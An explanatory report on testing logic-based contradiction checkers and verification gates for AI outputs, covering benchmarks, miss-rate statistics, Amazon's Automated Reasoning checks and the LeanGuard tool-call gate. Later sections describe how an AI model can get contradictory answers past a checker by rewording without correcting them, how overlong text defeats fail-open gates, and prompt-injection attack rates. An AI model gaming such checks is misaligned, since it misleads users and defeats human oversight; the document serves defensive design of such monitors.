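**Irrelevant statements** added to a test must not create contradictions of their own. *Logic Haystacks* (2025) describes a way to add thousands of them. A program starts with sets of 32 clauses and merges them in pairs. If the prover Vampire finds a contradiction in a merged set, the program deletes one of the clauses used in the proof and tests again, repeating this until the set is consistent. The largest sets have 4,096 clauses. A tester can then plant a contradiction in such a set, but has to check that the extra clauses don't allow a shorter proof of it.

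**The wording.** Blocksworld is a family of planning puzzles about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzles with everything renamed. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have the same structure. Language models from before late 2024 solved up to 62.6% of the original puzzles but fewer than 5% of the renamed ones. Renaming doesn't affect a solver's logic, but it may affect the language model that translates for the solver.

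### Separating logical misses from translation misses

The tester should run every set twice, once as hand-made formulas that go straight to the checker and once as text that goes through the whole pipeline.

| Hand-made formulas | Text | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The pipeline detected the contradiction |
| Alarm | No alarm | The translation lost or changed it |
| No alarm | No alarm | The checker can't find it, and the translation may also be wrong |
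| No alarm | Alarm | The translation changed the statements, so someone should read the core |

When a contradictory text raises no alarm, the tester can give the pipeline's formulas to a complete solver with plenty of time. If the solver finds a model, the translation into formulas lost the contradiction, and a better checker wouldn't have helped. If the solver finds a contradiction, the checker missed it.

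This often shows that the fault is in the translation. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports eleven cases in which Z3 wrongly rejected a valid argument. Each time, Z3's verdict was correct for the formulas it received. In one case, the language model had misread the double negative in a statement that there are no humans who are not made of glass. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a program looked for planted conflicts between legal documents, and every miss was caused by an error before the comparison step. One conflict was missed because the program had never extracted the event in question.

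Testers should also report separately how many translations fail to run. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes this as the usual practice, along with reporting accuracy among the translations that do run. Translations that fail to run are easy to spot, but most wrong translations are not. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a filter rejected formulas that were malformed, contradictory or true in every situation, but it caught only 28.4% of the translation errors.

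### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose a tester runs a checker on 1,000 contradictory sets of hand-made formulas. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| What the proof needs | Sets | Alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit resolution only | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Reasoning by cases | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 110 | 92% |
| Factoring | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Equality | 80 | 0 | 0% |
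| **All sets** | **1,000** | **900** | **90%** |

The 90% average depends as much on the mix of test cases as on the checker, so the checker may not catch nine out of ten contradictions in a buyer's own rules. It has no rules for equality and misses every contradiction that needs them. If the tester had left out the equality sets, the same checker would have scored 98%. If a company's rules refer to the same people by name and by account number, half of their contradictions might need equality reasoning, and the checker would then find only about 49% of the total.

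The other 20 misses in the table could be timeouts, and a faster computer might eliminate some of them. The 80 equality misses would remain no matter how often the tester repeated the test. A few small sets for each rule are enough to expose the kind of omission that causes them.

*Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) compares one library's offer of a digitised manuscript with another library's request. The offer requires exactly 30 days of actual use, but the request allows at most 10 days from start to finish. A checker that compares each type of condition separately misses this conflict because it never relates days of use to days elapsed. Mustafa and colleagues prove that this simple check is sound but incomplete, and they add a stronger one that catches such conflicts. Their benchmark sorts its 72 problems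 into 15 categories, so readers can see which kinds of reasoning a solver can handle.

Some test sets can't reveal a particular blind spot. *LogicSkills* (2026), for example, generates its problems in a logic without equality, so a checker could get a perfect score on them and still miss the contradiction about the file's owner and Dana. Averages can also hide weaknesses unrelated to rules, such as the trouble random testing had with clinical violations that needed many conditions to coincide.

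### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a checker misses a share p of all contradictions of some kind. It catches a randomly chosen one with probability 1 − p, and all of n independently chosen ones with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this probability is about 4.9%. So if the checker missed 1% or more of these contradictions, it would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. This is what people mean when they say that 300 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

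Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. With no misses, the limit is about 10% after 30 tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. If the 300 sets contain no equations, the result doesn't measure how often the checker misses contradictions that involve equality. If the sets are divided evenly among five kinds of reasoning, each kind has only 60 sets and a limit of about 5%. Supporting "below 1%" for each of the five kinds would take 1,500 sets in total.

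The tests must also be independent. If a generator only changes the names in one set of formulas, 300 of its tests prove little more than one. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) had this problem, since 37 of the 60 absurd sentences it planted in documents contained the phrase "dolphin choir".

A reported rate of zero may also describe only part of a system. *Can You Check That?* (2026) tests a program that can prove two network policies conflict but can't prove they are consistent. The program had a false-accept rate of 0.0%, but even if all 500 test items counted towards that figure, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. The system that uses the program still gave seven wrong answers out of 500, because it relies on a vote among language models when the program proves nothing.

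### ConInstruct, a benchmark with nine kinds of conflict

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice conflicts in users' instructions. The models judged the text without translating it into logic. The researchers wrote 100 requests, such as one for an email, and used GPT-4o to add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that conflict with these, so that one request asks for exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. The final set has 864 instructions with one conflict each, plus the 100 originals, which have none.

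The paper gives an F1 score for each kind of conflict, which mixes misses with false alarms. The detection rates can be worked out from these scores. If a model detects d of c conflicts and raises f false alarms, its F1 score is 2d/(d + c + f). Every kind shares the same 100 conflict-free instructions, so f is always the same, and for each of these three models only one value of f fits all nine scores:

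| Planted conflict | Cases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 100 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Keywords | 100 | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Phrases | 100 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Length | 100 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Format | 100 | 90% | 85% | 96% |
| Style | 100 | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Keyword against phrase | 100 | 47% | 94% | 100% |
| Phrase against content | 94 | 89% | 87% | 98% |
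| Phrase against style | 70 | 66% | 83% | 99% |
| **All conflicts** | **864** | **86%** | **92%** | **99%** |
| **False alarms** | **100** | **9%** | **8%** | **26%** |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 86% of the conflicts overall but fewer than half of those between a keyword and a phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed very few of any type, but it reported conflicts in 26 of the 100 instructions that had none. Some of its correct answers may therefore be lucky, since the models only had to say whether there was a conflict, not identify it. All three models are now at least a year old, so the table is more useful as an example of reporting results by type of conflict than as a guide to current models.

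The researchers always put the benchmark's conflicting constraint at the end of an instruction, and the conflict-free twin has nothing in its place. A model could therefore learn to treat any constraint added at the end as a sign of conflict. Adding a harmless constraint to the end of each conflict-free twin would prevent this.

### Where the right answers come from

A solver can supply the right answer for formulas, but for text, testers usually rely on people, who miss many contradictions. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in artificial legal documents, and human reviewers noticed only 43% of them. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) had a language model write groups of three documents in which the third makes the other two incompatible. Annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 groups.

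Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but some of the groups may not be contradictory. In one of their examples, the three documents can all be true. Two describe the same artist in identical words, and the third says that he devotes himself to a single pursuit. A tester can avoid such mistakes by writing the text from formulas that a solver has confirmed to be contradictory.

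Real documents make more convincing tests, but nobody has a complete list of their contradictions. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) uses 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers flagged in 353 scientific papers, so it leaves out any the reviewers overlooked. Comparing several checkers can at least prove that some miss contradictions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), every confirmed contradiction was missed by at least one combination of language model and prompt.

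Such comparisons also give a rough estimate of how many contradictions there are in total. Suppose checker A finds 20 real contradictions, checker B finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. B found half of A's contradictions, so if the two work independently, B probably finds about half of all contradictions, which puts the total at about 30. But if both checkers lack equality rules, they both miss the contradictions that can only be detected with those rules, and the estimate is too low.

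### Why planted contradictions may be too easy

Planted contradictions can contain clues that real ones lack. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) notes that early datasets taught language models to look for words such as "no" instead of comparing meanings. The difficulty also depends on which model inserts the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) had two language models insert errors into scientific papers and then filtered out the easy ones. The first filter for easy errors kept 84% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but only 19% of GPT-5's.

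In real documents, finding the two conflicting passages can be harder than seeing that they conflict. *Policy Central* (2026) tested this on policies that police forces use. Programs that retrieved similar passages and then had a language model judge them found at most 46% of the conflicts, while a more thorough method found 61.5%. Two conflicting rules may differ in one detail, but their passages don't look similar when the surrounding text deals with unrelated matters.

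AI systems also contradict themselves in ways that a planted sentence doesn't imitate. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of an answer that identifies a bronze vessel as a *zun* and ends by calling it a *ding*, another type of vessel. The paper counts this as a contradiction only if the answer never withdraws the earlier claim, so a checker has to recognise withdrawals. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that language models often make logical errors in their own proofs that they reject when shown the same step by itself. A test that shows a language model one planted error at a time may therefore overstate how well the model would check its own reasoning. Testers should add real outputs from the AI system they want to check, including a sample of those that raised no alarm.

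### Rewordings that should get the same verdict

Testers can find some misses without knowing beforehand whether a set of formulas is contradictory. They can rename the symbols, reorder the clauses or swap the two sides of an equation, none of which changes whether the set is contradictory. If a sound checker raises an alarm on one version but not on a second, it has missed a contradiction in the second.

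With text, a change of verdict usually points to a problem in the translation. *SymDiag* (2026) attributes a failure to the translation if a harmless rewrite makes the failure disappear. But the sentence itself may be ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translate each requirement several times and treat translations that aren't equivalent as a sign that the requirement has more than one plausible meaning. A tester should rewrite an ambiguous sentence before using it to count misses.

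In a similar test, *Time as Structure* asked language models which of two legal events came first, then asked again with the events switched. One model contradicted itself on 32% of the pairs and another on 52%. A program that derived both answers from a single timeline never contradicted itself, but it answered fewer than a third of the pairs.

However, comparing verdicts across rewordings can't reveal a missing inference rule. A checker without equality rules misses the contradiction about Dana in every version, so its verdicts all agree.

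## Deciding which verdict lets an output through

A checker's detection rate measures the share of contradictions it finds. How many reach the user also depends on whether the gate is fail-open, passing any output that raises no alarm, or fail-closed, passing only outputs the checker has proved acceptable. The same weakness in a checker lets too many outputs through a fail-open gate and too few through a fail-closed one.

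### One failed search in two gates

Take a checker without equality rules and two facts: the file's owner is Dana, and the owner has approved the deletion.

- **Fail-open gate:** An AI model claims, "Dana has not approved the deletion." The gate adds this claim to the facts and searches for a contradiction. The checker can't replace "the owner" with "Dana", so it finds none, and the false claim passes.
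- **Fail-closed gate:** An AI model claims, "Dana has approved the deletion." To prove this, the gate adds the opposite, "Dana has not approved the deletion", and searches for a contradiction. The checker finds none, so the gate blocks a true claim.

Both gates ran the same search on the same three statements. When the search failed, the fail-open gate let a contradiction through and the fail-closed gate kept a good answer from its user.

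Timeouts work the same way. When a server is overloaded, a fail-open gate passes more unchecked outputs, while a fail-closed gate blocks more good ones. Users will soon complain about missing answers, but they may never notice that a gate has stopped checking. Someone can also deliberately bypass a fail-open gate by making a text so long or complicated that the checker gives up.

A fail-closed gate still passes bad outputs if the translation is wrong, or if contradictory rules lead to empty approvals.

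### How many contradictions a fail-open gate passes

Suppose a checker raises no false alarms and detects 70% of the outputs that contain a contradiction. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are contradictory, the checker flags 70 of them. If the company discards those 70, it lets 930 outputs through, of which 30 (3.2%) are contradictory.

In general, contradictory outputs that pass the gate make up p(1 − r) of all outputs, and consistent outputs that pass make up 1 − p. The gate therefore passes 1 − pr of all outputs, and the contradictory share of those passed is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr).

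Companies often have the AI model revise a flagged output instead of discarding it, and a revision may hide the contradiction from the checker without removing it. Suppose an answer says, "We delete all logs after 30 days. You can look up a log from 90 days ago." After an alarm, the model changes the second sentence to "Activity records remain available for 90 days." If the translator gives "activity records" a different symbol from "logs", the checker raises no alarm, but the customer still gets a contradictory answer.

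If the company passes all 70 revised outputs and 30% of them still hide the contradiction, 21 more contradictory outputs get through. Adding the 30 that the checker missed gives 51 out of 1,000, or 5.1%. In general, the share of outputs that are contradictory and get through is p(1 − r) + prh, where h is the share of revisions that still hide the contradiction.

| Detection rate | Contradictory share if the company discards flagged outputs | Contradictory share if it revises and passes them |
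|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 3.0% |

Even a perfect checker leaves 3% of outputs contradictory after revision, so once the checker is good enough, the company gains more from inspecting revisions than from buying a better one.

A company rarely knows p, the share of outputs that contain a contradiction, but it can estimate p by dividing the share of outputs the checker flags by r, the share of contradictions it detects. If the checker flags 7% of outputs and detects 70% of contradictions in tests, p is about 10%. This estimate is too low if real contradictions are harder to detect than those in the tests.

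### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, the Amazon guardrail that translates each text several times, can prove that an answer follows from a company's policy, so a customer can use it to build a fail-closed gate. An and colleagues describe the product as working in two stages.

In the first stage, a program turns the policy document into a *policy model*, a list of variables and logical rules. It splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one. The program then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document became 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The program also warns of unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can read the rules in simplified English or test them with sample questions.

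The rules contain no "for every" statements, and each check concerns a single case, such as one passenger or one visitor. But the rules can involve multiplying unknown numbers, so the solver can't always reach a verdict in time.

The second stage checks a chatbot's answer. Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises, such as the customer's age, and a claim. A solver then compares the translations. A translation's confidence score is the share of the three that imply "if these premises hold, so does this claim" without making the premises contradictory. By default, all three must agree.

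The product returns the first of these verdicts that applies:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| NoTranslations | The language models can't express the text with the policy's variables |
| Impossible | The rules contradict the premises |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false |
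| Valid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is true |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with the rules and premises but doesn't follow from them |

The earlier question about park admission shows the steps. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that the visitor has $35.40. The claim is that the park won't let the visitor in. All three translations agree, so the confidence is 1.0. The solver then looks for a situation in which the claim is true and one in which it is false:

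- **Without credits:** Low-season admission costs $37.50. The 40% senior discount reduces this to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings it to $35.75. The visitor can't pay, so the claim is true.
- **With credits:** The discount is now only 25%, so the price with the processing fee is $38.125. The visitor buys $15 worth of credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. With tax on the $32.125 spent, the total is $35.3375. The visitor can pay, so the claim is false.

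The verdict is therefore Satisfiable. When asked to judge the answer directly, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled it valid. Their reasoning assumed that credits couldn't help because credits reduce the discount.

A gate that blocks only Invalid answers would let this one through. The same can happen when a rule leaves out the words "only if". AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives an example in which employees with at least a year of service get parental leave, and an answer offers leave after three months. AWS labels this Invalid. But the sample rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* only makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible, without excluding anyone else. With that rule alone, the answer is Satisfiable, and the gate would pass it.

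### What 99.4% "soundness" means for approved answers

An and colleagues tested the guardrail on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each three times for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answer was valid in 1,131 of these and wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to judge from the document in the other 558. Nobody had corrected the policy models by hand.

The guardrail approved 169 of the valid answers, a recall of 14.9%, and 10 answers that were not valid. Those 10 are 5.6% of its approvals but 0.6% of all its decisions. Its "soundness" of 99.4% is calculated from the second figure.

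They compared the guardrail with language models acting as judges and with LINC, a research program that also translates text into logic and takes a majority vote over a prover's verdicts:

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Wrong share of approvals | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Guardrail, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
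| Guardrail, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Guardrail, single translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 100% |

LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

The judge with extended thinking approved more than three times as many valid answers as the guardrail, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often (7.3% against 5.6%). That gap could be chance, because the guardrail had just ten wrong approvals, some perhaps repeats of the same question. Discarding four out of five of the judge's approvals at random would leave about 124 valid answers and 10 others, which is a "soundness" of 99.4% and a recall of 11%. Most of the guardrail's advantage in "soundness" therefore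 comes from approving fewer answers.

The guardrail stops 39 more bad answers than the judge but also blocks 453 more good ones, so it is the better choice if approving a bad answer does more harm than blocking about twelve good ones. A bank might well accept that trade-off to avoid promising a customer an interest rate it doesn't offer, but a help desk probably wouldn't.

Comparing translations improves the approvals somewhat. Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Comparison can't catch a mistake that all three language models make. It also can't catch an error in the policy model, because all three translations are checked against the same rules.

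The share of wrong approvals also depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are valid, so a buyer can't assume the 5.6% will hold for another chatbot. About two-thirds of the answers in the benchmark were valid. If the guardrail kept the same error rates, about 19% of its approvals would be wrong for a chatbot with only a third of its answers valid, and about 1.3% for one with 90% valid.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right, and that share was 42.4% on this benchmark. Approving every answer would have scored 67%. AWS may be referring to another test or measure, so a buyer should ask which one.

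Almost all the people who wrote the paper work for AWS, which sells the product. Their version of the benchmark isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. They made most of the bad answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

### Correcting the policy by hand

An and colleagues also tested what happens when a person corrects the policy model. They used Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test cases, of which 44 were valid:

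| | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 11 | 2 |
| After correction | 20 | 0 |

Recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, so even the corrected version blocked more than half of the good answers. The paper reports a wrong-approval rate of 8.7% before correction, but 2 out of 18 is 11.1%.

The test is too small to show that wrong approvals have disappeared. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 18 cases means the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. The person who corrected the policy had run some of the tests along the way, and only about a third of the tests were held back. The work took several hours, partly because the policy was unclear. For example, it offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still take the flight can claim it.

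### Revising answers until the guardrail approves them

The system can send a blocked answer back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the policy models. The share of answers rated Valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

How often rewriting an answer worked depended on its first verdict. Within five rounds, 83.3% of Invalid answers and 68.8% of Satisfiable ones became Valid, but only 24.6% of those with an ambiguous translation and none of the Impossible ones did. This makes sense because for a Satisfiable answer, the solver describes a situation in which the answer is false, and the chatbot can add the missing condition, for example that $35.40 is too little unless the visitor buys credits. But if the policy model lacks a variable or contains conflicting rules, rewriting the answer doesn't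 help.

These percentages are the guardrail's own verdicts, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were right. In a second experiment, on the earlier benchmark, up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 10.5% to 23.6%. The published rates imply that a panel of three language-model judges rejected about 43% of these approvals. But the same kind of panel had rejected two-thirds of the valid answers in the main test, so many of its objections may be mistaken.

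The clearest evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators judged unanswerable from the source documents. After the chatbot revised its answers, the guardrail approved an answer to one of these questions, the panel approved answers to nine, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved answers to all 14. That judge's overall approval rate rose from 42.0% to 99.8% with revision. Revising answers against a lenient checker can therefore get more of them approved without making them more accurate.

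### What customers have to set up themselves

The product doesn't block anything by itself. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, it only returns findings, and the customer's application decides what to do with them. The customer can therefore build either kind of gate, and may build a fail-open one by accident:

- **The check may not run.** With two of the three main ways of calling it, the developer has to tag the text. If the tags are missing, the request succeeds without an error but the check is skipped. AWS advises developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.
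- **"Valid" covers only the translated part.** AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The guardrail might call this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.
- **Untranslated text may pass.** For NoTranslations, the integration page suggests serving the answer without this check or using other filters. Its sample code ranks NoTranslations as milder than Valid, so an answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim counts as Valid overall. The concepts page, by contrast, tells customers to treat untranslated content as a warning sign.
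- **The revision loop may end in a pass.** AWS recommends a limit of two to five rounds. After that, the application can return a default message or the best answer so far with a warning. A gate that returns the best answer is no longer fail-closed.

The guardrail also doesn't detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI model in a text it reads.

AWS has since added a tool that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make translations less ambiguous (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves time, but once the first tool has fitted a policy to a set of tests, passing them is weak evidence that the policy is right. The customer also needs tests that the tool didn't use to change the policy.

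### LeanGuard, a gate on an agent's actions

A fail-closed gate works better when it checks actions instead of sentences. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a refund, and LeanGuard compares it with a policy written in Lean. It allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

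- At least one rule permits this type of call.
- Every requirement that applies is met, for example that the customer has confirmed the exchange.
- No rule forbids the call.
- LeanGuard could evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

The last condition prevents a common mistake. Suppose an agent may contact any customer who is not on a "do not contact" list. If the list fails to load, a poorly written program finds no customer on it and allows every call. LeanGuard treats the missing list as an error and denies the call.

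LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of earlier events, so an agent can't get a call approved by claiming the customer agreed. An attacker can't do so either by writing that claim into a document the agent reads. The rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions always match the logical meaning of the policy. Lean checks this proof once, when a developer builds the policy. For each call, LeanGuard only has to evaluate the rules in one known situation, which is much easier than searching all possible situations for a contradiction. If two requirements conflict, LeanGuard denies every call that both apply to. A contradiction in the policy therefore blocks good calls but doesn't lead to empty approvals.

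LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and phone companies. The policies had 45 rules for 43 tools.

| | No guard | LeanGuard, denial only | LeanGuard, denial with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a language-model judge found a broken rule | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

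Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they made none. The proof guarantees that there will be none, so this result doesn't show whether the policy is right. Using the original policy in ordinary language, the judge still found broken rules in about 6% of conversations. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy. In a few cases, the program that simulated customer confirmations had recorded one incorrectly.

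On a second benchmark, DTap, attackers tried to make the agents misbehave. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. But the policy in this test allowed the agents only to read data, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks rarely require changing data. The agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

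LeanGuard doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. Attacks whose harm lies in that text still succeeded in 30.2% of the guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of the unguarded ones.

Revising a denied call is safer than revising text. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search for small changes that would make a denied call acceptable, and it returns a change only with a proof that the policy allows the new call. For example, if an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and wants to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the 70 to 40 when the task permits a smaller amount. It found an acceptable change for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had denied because of a wrong value. The proof does not show that the customer wants the new call. The agents never received these changes, so the effect on real tasks is unknown.

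AWS has taken a similar approach. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, still in preview, that checks every tool call against approved rules and denies agents access to any tool a team hasn't allowed. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) reports AWS's claim that agents using it "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". The logic alone doesn't justify that claim, because a language model drafts the rules, and enforcing a wrong rule perfectly still leads to wrong decisions.

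### The case for fail-open checkers

A fail-closed gate, which serves only approved answers, often withholds too many good ones. On the benchmark, a company using Amazon's guardrail this way would have withheld 85% of the good answers. Many useful outputs, such as summaries, advice and poems, also can't be proved from any set of rules. For these, a company can look for contradictions or not use a logic checker.

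A checker that raises no false alarms is easy to add, because it never blocks a consistent output as long as the translation is right. Adding it can only reduce the number of contradictions that get past the existing checks. If a language-model judge misses 30% of contradictions and the checker also misses 30%, the two together miss 9%, provided their misses are independent.

People are also more likely to act on alarms that are nearly always right. RacerD, Facebook's program for finding data races, is a precedent. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. RacerD's designers gave up on finding every race so that its reports would be reliable. Programmers at Facebook fixed thousands of the problems it reported before the code reached users. Researchers later proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version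 of RacerD never raises a false alarm.

Facebook's use of RacerD supports using such a checker to find mistakes, but it is weaker support for making one the only test an output must pass. Facebook's programmers didn't take a lack of warnings from RacerD as proof that their code was safe. They also wanted to remove the data races it found, whereas an AI model may revise its answer only to pass the check.

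### The case against them

**False assurance.** Reviewers may read less carefully once a checker has passed an output. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 outputs are contradictory and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A company then adds a checker that catches 70. If reviewers read as carefully as before and catch 80% of the remaining 30, only 6 get through. If they stop reading what the checker has passed, all 30 get through, 10 more than without the checker. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' work as well as its checker's.

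**Misses that repeat.** A checker without equality rules misses the same kind of contradiction every time, for every customer who uses it, while a tired reviewer may overlook one today and notice a similar one tomorrow. If two checks miss the same kinds of contradiction, together they could still miss up to 30%, rather than the calculated 9%.

An AI model can get a contradictory answer past the checker by repeatedly rewording it without correcting it. If each version has a 30% chance of escaping detection, about 66% of these answers will have passed by the third version. If a developer also trains the model on the checker's verdicts, the training rewards whatever wording gets through, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

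A company can reduce this pressure by limiting the number of revisions and keeping every version. A reviewer can then compare the revised answer with the statements in the original core. If neither conflicting claim has changed in meaning, the contradiction remains. The company can also test the final version with a second checker whose verdicts the AI model never sees.

All three problems are worse when a miss would do serious harm. *Position* recommends symbolic checks where people can write down the hard constraints, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and where violations have serious consequences. It also points out that average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular output is correct. When an agent moves money or deletes files, a company can usually state the conditions and check them, so a fail-closed gate is feasible. For a rule such as "do not mislead customers",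 a person has to review the outputs instead.

### An action for each verdict

Before installing the checker, a company should decide what happens after each verdict, because otherwise the software's default settings will apply. In the table below, stakes are low if a person will read the output and can easily undo a mistake, as with a draft email. They are high if a mistake could cause serious or permanent harm, as with a payment or advice about a drug. The table applies to answers about a set of rules and to actions that the rules govern.

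| Verdict | Low stakes: action | Low stakes: reviewer | High stakes: action | High stakes: reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output contradicts the rules | Revise once and test again | The user, if the alarm remains | Block | A subject expert compares the core with the text |
| The output follows from rules that have a model, and the whole text was translated | Pass | Nobody, apart from occasional samples | Pass | A subject expert checks a regular random sample |
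| The output is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them | Pass with a note on the missing condition | The user | Block until someone supplies the condition | A subject expert |
| Undecided, for example after a timeout | Pass, marked "not checked" | An engineer tracks how often this happens | Block and try another solver | A subject expert, if the second solver also fails |
| The translation is ambiguous or incomplete | Pass, marked "not checked" | The user | Block | A subject expert reads the original text |
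| The rules contradict one another | Pass, marked "not checked", and repair the rules | The person responsible for the rules | Block everything that depends on the rules | The person responsible for the rules and a subject expert |
| A revised output no longer raises an alarm | Pass and keep both versions | An engineer checks samples | Block until someone has compared the versions | A subject expert who sees the original alarm |
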